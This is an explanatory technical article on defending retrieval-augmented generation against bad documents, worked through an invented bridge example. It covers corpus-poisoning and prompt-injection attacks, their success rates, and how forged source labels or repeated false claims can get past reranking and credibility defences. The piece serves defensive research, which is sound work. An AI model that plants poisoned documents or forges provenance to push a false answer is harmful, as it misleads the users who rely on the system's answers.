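# Confidence weighting and written reasoning as defences against bad documents in retrieval-augmented generation

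## How bad documents reach the model, and an example

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for documents relevant to a question, and a language model receives them with the question and writes an answer. Without these documents, the model can state only what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge), which ends at some date and is limited in specialised fields. RAG fills some of these gaps, and AI search tools use it, as do chatbots that answer from a company's own files. But the answer then depends on text that often nobody has checked. Some of that text is irrelevant, some is outdated or wrong, and occasionally someone has planted a document to produce a wrong answer.

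### From question to answer

Gao, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, divide the basic procedure into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens before anyone asks anything. The system turns its files into plain text, cuts the text into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts of similar meaning. When a question *q* arrives, the system embeds it too and gives every document *d* a relevance score:

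$$s(q,d) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f_Q(q),\, f_D(d)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_D$ are the encoders for questions and documents, and sim measures closeness, usually as the dot product or cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The retriever scores the documents and returns the *k* with the highest scores, the "top *k*". Many experiments set *k* to five. Some retrievers match words instead of using embeddings, which takes little computation but can miss a paraphrase (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*). The system then puts the question and the *k* documents into one prompt, and the model writes the answer. Depending on its instructions, the model may also draw on its parametric knowledge or must keep to the documents.

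No step in this procedure tests whether a document is true. Standard retrievers can't check this before a text enters the index, according to *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026). The relevance score doesn't correct for this later. A sentence that dates a bridge to 1972 and one that dates it to 1964 differ by two digits, so both match a question about the bridge's opening roughly equally well.

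### A bridge and five documents

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The true answer is 1964, and the collection holds five relevant documents. The bridge, documents and scores in this example are invented.

| Document | Source | Relevance score | Year it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Government archive | 0.80 | 1964 |
| D2 | Planted blog | 0.90 | 1972 |
| D3 | User post copying D2 | 0.88 | 1972 |
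| D4 | Established newspaper | 0.78 | 1964 |
| D5 | An organisation's report on another bridge of the same name | 0.84 | 1951 |

With *k* = 3, the prompt would contain D2, D3 and D5, none of which gives the right year. With *k* = 5, it would contain two documents that give 1964, two that give 1972 and one that gives 1951. Counting documents would leave 1964 and 1972 tied, and even that overstates the support for 1972, because D3 copies D2 and adds no evidence of its own. D5 gives the correct date for a different bridge.

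The scores put every unhelpful document above every helpful one. That is an unlucky draw, though not a far-fetched one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, told models to reply "NO-RESPONSE" whenever a passage did not contain the answer, and defined the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage *p* as the probability that the model replies with something else:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

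Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, with every retrieval method they tried. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, raised the average distracting effect among the top five. Their explanation is that passages that can mislead the retriever are also good at misleading the model. This applies to documents like D5. A planted document has a simpler reason to rank high, since its author wants the system to find it.

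### Kinds of contamination

A contaminated context is a set of retrieved documents that includes at least one bad document. Bad documents differ in whether the error is deliberate and whether they look relevant to the question.

| Kind | Does someone intend the error? | Does it look relevant? | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | No | No | A page of rules for the card game bridge |
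| Distractor | No | Yes | D5 |
| Outdated statement | No | Yes | A 1962 brochure with the planned opening year |
| Honest error | No | Yes | A guidebook that misprints 1964 as 1946 |
| Poisoned document | Yes | Yes | D2 |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes, if it is to reach the model | A page that orders the model to answer "1972" |

Plainly irrelevant text seems to be the least harmful of these. Amiraz and colleagues cite earlier work in which distractors lowered answer quality but random passages did not, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites evidence that some off-topic documents can even help. *NOVA* (2026) separates distractors, also called hard negatives, into passages that give true facts about the right subject but not the answer, passages about the same relation between other things, and general background. D5 is closest to the second kind because it gives the opening date of the wrong bridge.

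A small experiment by Dai and colleagues shows how much bad passages can hurt. They gave LLaMA-2-7B-Chat 500 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia. With no documents, the model gave the reference answer 23.6% of the time. With one good passage among nine bad ones, that rose only to 26.6%. With bad passages alone, it fell to 8.0%, so the model failed on questions it had answered correctly without documents. The bad passages came from a retriever, so most of them were more like distractors than random text. LLaMA-2-7B is small and old, and the exact figures probably don't carry over to current models.

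Documents about a namesake are harder to handle, because sometimes they belong in the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor, and a third gives a fabricated 1998. A good answer reports the first two years and leaves out the third, so a defence that always picks a single answer would get this question wrong. In the bridge example, the user means one particular bridge, so 1951 is wrong. If the question had left open which bridge was meant, 1951 would belong in the answer. The paper also introduces RAMDocs, a test set of 500 questions in which ambiguity, misinformation and noise occur together. Each question has 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.

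Outdated statements were often correct when written. When a system cuts a document into passages, a sentence can lose the date that qualified it, so a brochure's "will open next year" reads as current. *RAGStress* (2026) simulates honest errors by using a language model to rewrite clean documents with four types of corruption, including numeric typos, each at three levels from subtle to obvious.

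A misprinted year and a planted one can look identical on the page. Intent still matters because an attacker, unlike a careless typist, may repeat the false claim in several documents, imitate a trusted source and change tactics when a filter blocks the attack.

### What an attacker needs

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the threat that most later work starts from. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and can add texts to the collection but cannot read it, and cannot inspect or query the language model. Adding texts is easy where the collection draws on open sources, since anyone can edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website. An insider can also add a file to a company's private store.

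Attackers differ in what they know about the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, as when the retriever has been publicly released. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither see the parameters nor query the retriever. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers into four types by their access to the system's internals and their knowledge of its data. The weakest type can only ask questions and read the answers. Other attacks target the retriever itself or alter the user's prompt, but these require deeper access than posting a web page.

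Whatever the attacker knows, a planted text works only if it scores high enough to enter the top *k* and the model then accepts what it claims. A prompt injection must also reach the top *k*, but it gives the model a command instead of making a claim. A filter that looks for commands can therefore catch it, but will pass a poisoned document that merely states a false date.

*PoisonedRAG* reports an attack success rate above 90% with five planted texts per question. Zou and colleagues chose 100 short factual questions from each of three datasets, whose collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The retriever returned the five top-ranked texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2, the black-box attack produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one passage) and 91% from MS-MARCO (questions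 from web searches). Without an attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly, respectively.

The test is lopsided because there are five planted texts for the five places in the prompt. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved documents were planted, so the 97% figure reflects how a model answers when almost every document it reads agrees on a falsehood. In the bridge example, only two of the five documents give the false year, which leaves three others for a defence to use.

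Later measurements are lower. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran the black-box attack against GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions. When they added more texts containing the correct answer to the collection, success fell to 11% with a medium addition and 3% with a large one. Much of that fall occurred at retrieval, because the extra texts displaced planted ones from the top five. In *DenialRAG* (2026), all five attacks succeeded less often against frontier models than against cheaper ones. PoisonedRAG with a single planted text succeeded 54.7% of the time against the cheaper models and 42.8% against the frontier models. So 90% is a poor estimate of the risk today to a system with many correct texts in its collection, but 42.8% is still high for an attack that plants only one text.

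Prompt injection shows how much these rankings depend on the setup. On Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues found it weaker than their own attack (62% against 97%), while Zhang and colleagues found it stronger than that attack in their tests (94% against 62%).

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Strict exact match requires the answer to be the same string as the reference, so if the reference is "1964", the answer "It opened in 1964" is marked wrong. Many researchers, including Amiraz and colleagues, use a looser form that accepts any answer containing the reference.

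The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues measured it by the same loose matching and found that human readers got similar figures. The matching is less reliable when the system retrieves good and bad documents together, because an answer can mention the attacker's claim without endorsing it. For example, "The bridge opened in 1964, although a blog claims 1972" contains the attacker's year and would count as a success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, examined 100 answers to HotpotQA questions, with one planted text per question and no defence. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of them, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as uncertain.

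Accuracy and attack success do not always add up to 100%, because the system may give a third answer, such as 1951, or decline to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a refusal normally counts as a failed attack, so a defence can report an attack success rate near zero by refusing most questions. A low rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

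A filter's false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it removes, and its miss rate is the share of bad documents it lets through. Both depend on the operating point, which is the threshold the filter uses in practice. A filter that dropped every document with a relevance score below 0.85 would remove D1 and D4, a false-positive rate of 100%, and keep D2 and D3.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad document gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The bridge example has three bad documents and two good ones, which make six pairs. If we treat low relevance as the sign of a bad document, the AUROC is 0, because the bad document has the higher relevance in every pair.

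A detector with a good AUROC can still make bad decisions if its threshold is in the wrong place. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) altered the poisoned texts in a medical test. Their own detector kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of those texts at its set threshold. They also found that many test attacks contain telltale signs that make detection look easier than it is.

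### Two families of defence

Defences can act at almost any point, from choosing what enters the index to checking the finished answer. Many belong to one of two broad families, confidence weighting and chain-of-thought grounding. Confidence weighting gives some documents or sources more influence than others, based for instance on the source's record, agreement with other documents or consistency with what the model learned in training. Filtering is the extreme case, in which some documents get a weight of zero. In chain-of-thought grounding, the model is prompted or trained to assess the retrieved evidence in written steps before it answers.

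Confidence weighting and written reasoning each cover several methods, and each method has its own name, assumptions and weaknesses. Some methods do both, for example by having the model write down how reliable each document seems and then rely on those ratings.

To answer 1964, a weighting scheme has to weight D1 and D4 above two documents that the retriever ranks higher, and it needs a basis other than relevance for doing so. A model that reasons in writing can detect that D5 describes another bridge, if the passage makes that clear, and perhaps that D3 repeats D2. The false year in D2 is harder to detect because nothing in the sentence itself shows that it is wrong.

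## What "confidence" in a document can mean

A weighting scheme needs a score for each document, and RAG methods obtain it in at least four ways. Papers call most of these scores "confidence" or "trust", so methods that measure quite different things can look alike.

Confidence in a document can mean the retriever's relevance score, the source's reliability, or the document's usefulness. Reliability is the probability that what a source states is true. A system has to estimate it, for instance from how often the source agrees with others. Usefulness is how much a document changes a particular model's answer, so an accurate document isn't useful if the model would give the same answer without it. Answer confidence applies to the answer, not to any document. Researchers measure it using the model's token probabilities, how often repeated answers agree, or a percentage the model states.

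In the bridge example, these four numbers diverge. D2 has the highest relevance score, 0.90, but gives a false year. D5 comes from an organisation that may be reliable, and its date is correct, but for another bridge. D1 is relevant, reliable and correct, but it does not improve the answer of a model that would have said 1964 without it. A model that reads D2 and D3 may answer 1972 with 95% confidence because both documents give that year. To pick out D1 and D4, a system has to know both that a document is about the right bridge and that its source is reliable, and none of the four numbers measures both.

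### Corrective RAG: grading for relevance

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, put a small grading model between the retriever and the language model. They fine-tuned it on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works that names the right Wikipedia article for each question. Passages from that article served as good examples, and other retrieved passages, similar to the question but not relevant, served as bad ones. The grader scores each document separately against the question, and two thresholds decide what happens next:

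- If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the system keeps the retrieved documents, cuts them into strips of a few sentences, drops the strips with low scores and joins the rest.
- If every document scores below the lower threshold, the system discards them all and searches the web instead.
- In all other cases it does both and gives the model the two sets of text together.

With a LLaMA-2-7B model, Corrective RAG raised accuracy over plain RAG from 50.5% to 54.9% on PopQA, and from 48.9% to 59.5% on PubHealth, a set of true-or-false health claims. Because Corrective RAG can also draw on web search, Yan and colleagues tested plain RAG with the web results added, and it reached 52.2% on PopQA. Without the step that drops irrelevant strips of text, Corrective RAG fell to 49.8%, below plain RAG. Removing any one of the three actions lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.7 points.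 Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trimming irrelevant sentences, and less from deciding whether to keep or discard a document.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reran the method with the same grader and a different small model, and got a similar gain on PopQA (51.4% to 54.4%) in a single run. He also used SHAP, a technique that divides a score among the words of the input, and found that matching names affected the grade most. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the grade of his own article and lowered that of an article about mitochondria. This analysis covers only nine cases, but it fits the result on a set of science questions, which seldom depend on a person's name. The grader put 88.3% of them in the uncertain middle class. A high grade also did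 not guarantee a right answer. On PopQA's 40 questions about religion, the grader's most frequent verdict was "correct", but the system answered only 5% of them correctly.

A grader that matches names would probably pass D2, D3 and D5, since all three name the bridge and mention its opening. One passing document prevents the switch to web search, so the system would not look for more support for 1964. The trimming step would keep the sentence containing 1972 because it is the most relevant one in D2. Yan and colleagues describe the grader as a check on both relevance and reliability, but its training examples contained information only about relevance. It is a reasonable defence against off-topic text and some distractors, but not against false statements on the right subject.

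### CAR: ranking by the effect on the model

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CAR* (short for Confidence-Aware Reranking), measure usefulness instead. They have the model answer the question ten times without documents, group the answers by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's stability, $\hat c(q)$. Then they do the same with one document *d* in the prompt and take the difference:

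$$\hat\Delta(q,d) = \hat c(q,d) - \hat c(q)$$

If the model is stable without documents, meaning that $\hat c(q)$ reaches a set threshold, CAR keeps the retriever's order. Otherwise it promotes documents whose $\hat\Delta$ is at least a margin *m*, demotes those at or below −*m*, and places the rest in between. Documents within each of these three groups stay in the retriever's order.

Suppose that, without documents, the model answers 1964 four times out of ten and its other six answers vary. Then $\hat c(q)$ is 0.4, which is below the threshold. With a margin of 0.2 and made-up results for each document, CAR would do the following.

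| Document | Relevance score | Commonest answer with this document | Stability | Change | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 0.90 | 1972 | 0.9 | +0.5 | Promote |
| D3 | 0.88 | 1972 | 0.8 | +0.4 | Promote |
| D5 | 0.84 | 1951 | 0.5 | +0.1 | Keep |
| D1 | 0.80 | 1964 | 0.9 | +0.5 | Promote |
| D4 | 0.78 | 1964 | 0.9 | +0.5 | Promote |

The new order is D2, D3, D1, D4, D5. With *k* = 3, the model would now receive D1 instead of D5, which is an improvement, but the two false documents still come first. D2 made the model more confident, and CAR cannot distinguish this from the effect of D1. Because CAR tests documents one at a time, it also cannot detect that D3 copies D2 or that D1 contradicts both. Song and colleagues concede that a model can be "stably wrong" and that their signal does not systematically capture redundancy or conflict among documents.

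CAR could demote a false document only under fairly narrow conditions. If the model has learned the right year well, its answers are stable, so CAR does nothing and D2 stays on top. If it has learned nothing about the bridge, D2 makes its answers more stable and moves up. If it has learned the right year only weakly, D2 may split its answers between 1964 and 1972, which lowers stability and can push D2 down. The same would happen to a true document that contradicted a weakly learned mistake.

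The reported gains are small except in one case. Song and colleagues tested CAR with seven ranking methods on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, a fact-checking set. They measured NDCG@5, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first five. With a word-matching retriever, CAR raised it by 5.5% on average. One weak method, which asks a language model whether each document is relevant, yes or no, gained 29.9%, while the other six averaged about 1.5%. The three strongest methods gained at most 0.1%. On 2,728 Natural Questions items, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers rose from 14.74 to 15.17 on a scale of 100. None of these tests included planted falsehoods, and because NDCG measures relevance, CAR's score would not fall if it promoted a relevant document that is false. CAR also takes a lot of computation. For ten candidate documents,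 it can need 110 sampled answers per question, plus the comparisons that group them by meaning.

### Expected calibration error

Corrective RAG and CAR use confidence to choose documents. Confidence in the final answer has another use, which is to tell the user when to doubt it. For that, the number itself has to be right: of the answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. It sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

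$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc is the share that are right, and conf is their average confidence. For example, ten answers might fall into three bins, with the other seven empty.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
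| 95% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.19, and nearly all of it comes from the top row. If a planted document makes one of the two right answers in that row wrong and the model still states 95% confidence, the share right falls to 25%, the gap grows to 0.70 and the ECE rises to 0.29, although the model is no more confident than before.

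A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Six of the original ten answers are right, so a model that stated 60% confidence for all ten would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

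### How bad passages raise false certainty

*NOVA* applies both measures to models that read retrieved documents and state their confidence as a percentage. It tests four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on four benchmarks: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, Bamboogle (questions that combine two facts) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps). Each model received three Wikipedia passages per question and reasoned in writing before it answered. Averaged over the benchmarks, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. Calibration was much better on StrategyQA, where ECE was 0.17 to 0.27. On Bamboogle, ECE reached 0.76 in the worst case.

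To find the cause, *NOVA* compares prompts that hold only a passage with the right answer to prompts that add two bad passages of one kind, which Gemini-2.5-Pro generated for the test. The comparison uses questions from Natural Questions and Bamboogle and two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Passages that supported a wrong answer raised ECE the most, by 31.6% for the first model and 35.1% for the second. The models picked one of the competing answers and stated about the same confidence, on average, as when nothing contradicted the good passage. The altered version of the ten answers above shows the same situation.

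Irrelevant passages, and passages on the right subject that lacked the answer, had a different effect. They contradicted nothing and gave the model no more reason to be sure, but average confidence rose when they were present. Completely irrelevant passages lowered AUROC by 8.6% for the first model and 15.7% for the second, more than the on-topic passages did. Irrelevant text can therefore make stated confidence less reliable, even when the prompt also contains a passage with the right answer.

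### Judging the passages first

The remedy in *NOVA* is to train the model to classify the passages before it states an answer and a confidence. The model should fall back on its parametric knowledge when passages contradict each other or when none of them helps, and it should ignore irrelevant passages.

The model generates its own training examples. It receives HotpotQA questions with three passages each, in mixtures that contain a contradiction, the right passage with harmless noise, or no useful passage. It writes several responses to each question. In each response, it judges whether each passage can answer the question and whether the passages as a group point to one answer, then gives its answer and a confidence. A filter removes responses that misjudge a passage or fail to apply the relevant rule. Of the remaining responses to each question, the filter keeps the one whose confidence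 is closest to 100% if the answer is right, or to 0% if it is wrong. Balancing the three mixtures leaves about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning.

The table gives the average ECE over the four models. The middle column is for untrained models that had the three rules in their prompt.

| Passages in the test | Ordinary prompt | Rules in the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three generated passages, four benchmarks | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
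| Five generated passages, two benchmarks | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Passages from a real retriever, four benchmarks | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, achieves about half of the improvement in the first two tests. Fine-tuning on the answers and confidences without the written judgements left average ECE in the first test at 0.41. This is decent evidence that the judgements matter and that the model isn't just learning to state lower confidences. AUROC in the first test also rose, from 0.66 to 0.73. The result with a real retriever is the most encouraging because the model had trained only on generated passages.

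However, *NOVA* cites an earlier standard by which an ECE above 0.25 is unsatisfactory, and all four trained models still average above 0.25 in the first test. The models are small, and the questions have short answers.

The rule for contradictions also has drawbacks. If the model has never heard of the bridge, it has no knowledge to fall back on when D1 and D2 contradict each other, so it should report low confidence. That is appropriate, but it leaves a correct archive record unused. If the model's own knowledge is out of date, one planted contradiction might be enough to make it set aside a newer, correct document. *NOVA* acknowledges the first drawback, stating that the rule is meant to prevent overconfidence and may lower the model's confidence without correcting the answer.

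### Confidence on medical questions

In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) derived confidence from probabilities rather than from the model's own statement of it. They gave nine models multiple-choice medical questions and used the probability of the most likely option as the confidence. The prompt contained a passage that explained the right answer, that passage plus two from unrelated questions, or three unrelated passages. They reported adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that avoids bins with very few answers, in percentage points.

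In their introduction, Ozaki and colleagues report that unrelated documents rarely raised confidence, but one of the models they single out for good behaviour became more confident in its wrong answers. On 2,206 questions from the MedMCQA set, Phi-3.5 had a calibration error of 5.6 without documents. With three unrelated passages, the error rose to between 34 and 43, depending on their position in the prompt. The model's average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 0.51 to between 0.80 and 0.84. Its accuracy stayed at about 52% in the best case and fell to 39% in the worst. The calibration error of the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, rose less, from 4.0 to between 19 and 24.

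A good passage can also worsen calibration. Llama 2 70B had a calibration error of 2.2 without documents and 22.4 with the right passage at the start of the prompt. Accuracy rose from 38% to 73%, but average confidence was only about 50%, so the model had become underconfident. To act on a calibration error, one therefore has to know whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Ozaki and colleagues did not test passages that contradict the right answer, the kind that did the most damage in *NOVA*.

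### Whether clean calibration carries over

Correcting a model's confidence after training is less expensive than retraining it. One asks the model questions with known answers, records how often it is right at each level of confidence and replaces the stated confidence with that share. In the original ten answers, 95% would become 50%, 75% would stay the same and 55% would become 50%, which would bring ECE to zero.

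If the planted document then makes one of the top-row answers wrong, the corrected figure is still 50%, but only 25% of those answers are right, and ECE rises back to 0.10. The correction uses only the stated confidence, which is 95% with or without the planted document. No rule based on stated confidence alone can be right in both cases if accuracy at the same confidence differs between them. *NOVA* found that average confidence stayed similar but calibration became much worse when false passages were present, so there is good reason to expect this failure in practice.

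Methods with statistical guarantees have the same problem. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which uses reserved data to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. It treats the retriever's score for a passage as a prediction that the passage is trustworthy. The guarantee depends on the reserved data and the new data being exchangeable, which roughly means that both come from the same mixture in no special order. An attacker who adds documents after the threshold is set breaks this assumption. Because D2 has a higher retrieval score than D1, any minimum score that admits D1 also admits D2.

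Confidence measured before the model reads any documents avoids the problem at least in part, because bad documents cannot distort it. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) has the model answer first without documents and use its confidence in that answer to decide whether to read zero, one or five passages. The confidence thresholds for this decision come from a separate set of questions and keep the average number of passages per question under a cap.

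However, what the confidence implies for retrieval depends on the collection. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same 1,997 trivia questions with two sources of passages. With small pools of passages that usually held the answer, reading five passages raised accuracy from 54.1% to 84.1% and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 3.7% of the questions. With passages from a 3.5-million-passage Wikipedia index, accuracy rose only to 55.5%, and correct answers became wrong on 13.2% of the questions. The larger Qwen3-32B did worse with five Wikipedia passages (61.6%) than with none (68.2%).

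Once the budget allows a passage per question, skipping retrieval when the model is confident beats the best policy that ignores confidence by at most 1.1 points with the pools. On Wikipedia, the same approach gained about five points for the smaller model. A threshold tuned on the pools would therefore probably retrieve too often on Wikipedia, the worse collection. Recalibrating the confidence would not help, because a correction that keeps the answers in the same order leaves the same questions above the tuned threshold. Dong and colleagues confirmed that it changed none of their decisions. Neither source contained planted documents, so the comparison shows only the effect of a drop in ordinary quality, and an attack could well have a larger effect.

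Answers can go wrong even when retrieval isn't obviously bad. In *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (2026), annotators examined 60 cases in which retrieval seemed to have made an answer worse. In most of the cases where it really had, the model made a comparison error or switched to the wrong entity, as when a model takes its date from D5. The annotators usually blamed the model's handling of the evidence, not the retriever.

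We should therefore not expect calibration fitted on clean data to hold on contaminated data, except for confidence measured before the model reads any documents. It is safer to fit the calibration on a mixture that includes contradictions and distractors, as *NOVA* does in training. That may work reasonably well for honest errors and namesakes, because their frequency can be estimated from the collection. But an attacker can change the mixture at will, and a setting chosen on one mixture can fail badly on another. Kumar and Sahaym's detector, for example, still ranked altered texts well but missed nearly all of them at its fixed threshold.

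## Weighting documents by the reliability of their source

A system can also judge a document by who published it. The simplest scheme fixes a weight for each type of source before any question arrives. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the relevance score by such a weight. They call it a prior because it comes from their general assumptions and not from data:

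$$\mathrm{score}(q,d) = s(q,d) \times \lambda(t_d)$$

Here $t_d$ is the type of source that document *d* comes from, and $\lambda$ is the prior for that type. The priors were chosen with health information in mind: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The same priors reorder the bridge documents as follows.

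| Document | Source type | Relevance score | Prior | Product | Year it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Government | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 1964 |
| D5 | Organisation's report | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.588 | 1951 |
| D4 | Established news | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.585 | 1964 |
| D2 | Blog | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 1972 |
| D3 | User post | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.352 | 1972 |

With *k* = 3, the model now receives D1, D5 and D4, two of which give the right year. Both false documents fall to the bottom, because a blog would need 1.8 times the relevance of a government page to outrank it. But the report on the wrong bridge stays just ahead of the correct newspaper, because its relevance score is 7.7% higher and the newspaper's prior is only 7.1% higher than that of the organisation behind the report. A prior describes the publisher, so it doesn't penalise an accurate document for being about a different subject.

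Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the rule on 120 health documents. They wrote ten of these themselves, as false texts resembling the test questions, and labelled them as user posts or AI-generated text. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most relevant documents and reordered them by the product. The share of on-topic documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Whether a document counted as on-topic did not depend on its source, so the rule can only have raised this share because on-topic documents tended to come from source types with high priors.

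The planted texts' share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Every question still had at least one planted text in its top five. The experiment included no significance test, and a change of two places in 50 would probably not have been significant.

This is a weak result for a test that favoured the method, since every planted text carried a label with a low prior. A collection of 120 documents may not hold enough well-sourced documents on each topic to fill five places. Reranking can also push out a harmless blog post and let a planted text move up, which is the paper's explanation for the two questions that got worse. The exact priors seem to matter less than a clear gap between good and bad sources. On four of the questions, on-topic precision was 0.50 without priors, 0.55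 with priors close together and 0.80 with the standard set, and widening the gap further did not improve it.

### False source labels

All of this assumes the source labels are right. If an attacker gets D2 labelled as a government document, its product becomes 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and it moves to first place, followed by D1 and D5. With *k* = 3, the prompt contains one document for each of the three years. If D3 also carries the false label, its product is 0.792, the top three are D2, D3 and D1, and 1972 has a majority again.

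Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon warn that an attacker who knows the priors could forge a source label, and they found that planted texts with false labels were harder to suppress. How hard a label is to forge depends on where it comes from. The web address from which the system downloaded a page is fairly difficult to fake. A form field that the uploader fills in is easy to fake, and so is an official-looking style if a classifier guesses the source from the text. On a site that anyone can edit, the address is genuine but is weak evidence of who wrote a given sentence.

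An optional step in their method creates a similar weakness without any forgery. It raises a document's prior according to the priors of its nearest neighbours in the collection. A planted text that closely imitates a government page would have that page as a neighbour, which would raise the planted text's own prior. In their small collection, the step made little difference.

### Credibility labels in the prompt

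Reranking affects which documents reach the model, but the model may still rely on the wrong one. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on documents that contradict each other and found that the models prefer information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. However, repeating a claim from the less credible sources was enough to reverse this preference. If D3 repeats D2, it could therefore cancel the advantage that D1 gets from its source. Schuster's correction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

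Two methods from 2024 tell the model explicitly how far to trust each document. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. The label combines relevance *R*, source reliability *S* and the document's age *T*, where *R* and *S* are levels from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

$$\mathrm{Cred} = \min\big(\max(R - \lfloor T/\text{threshold} \rfloor,\ 1),\ S\big)$$

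A document loses one level for each full threshold period of age, and the final label is the lower of the two remaining levels. D2 gets "low" because of its source, despite its high relevance. The age rule also marks down the 1962 brochure with the planned opening year, but it would do the same to an archive record from 1964, even though an opening date doesn't become outdated. Pan and colleagues had a language model choose the threshold for each news question from options between one week and six months. None of these suits a question about history.

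They tested the labels on 480 multiple-choice news questions, with real articles and fake ones that language models had written. The table shows accuracy when three quarters of the articles were fake. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Labels, after training to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
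| Mistral-7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% | not trained |

Without labels, all four models did worse than guessing. Labels helped ChatGPT a lot, but both Llama models stayed below 25% even with them. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question, the labelled documents and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then trained the smaller models to produce such explanations. The trained models also made use of labels that reflected the source, even though the labels in their training data measured only relevance.

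Some of the gain comes from fine-tuning in general. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the same questions without labels or explanations, reached 38.3% with labelled documents in one table and 42.7% in another, not far below the full method's 44.2%. The full method had a larger advantage on HotpotQA (50.9% against 37.2%). ChatGPT reached 45.0% on the news questions without fine-tuning when prompted to analyse the content and credibility of each document.

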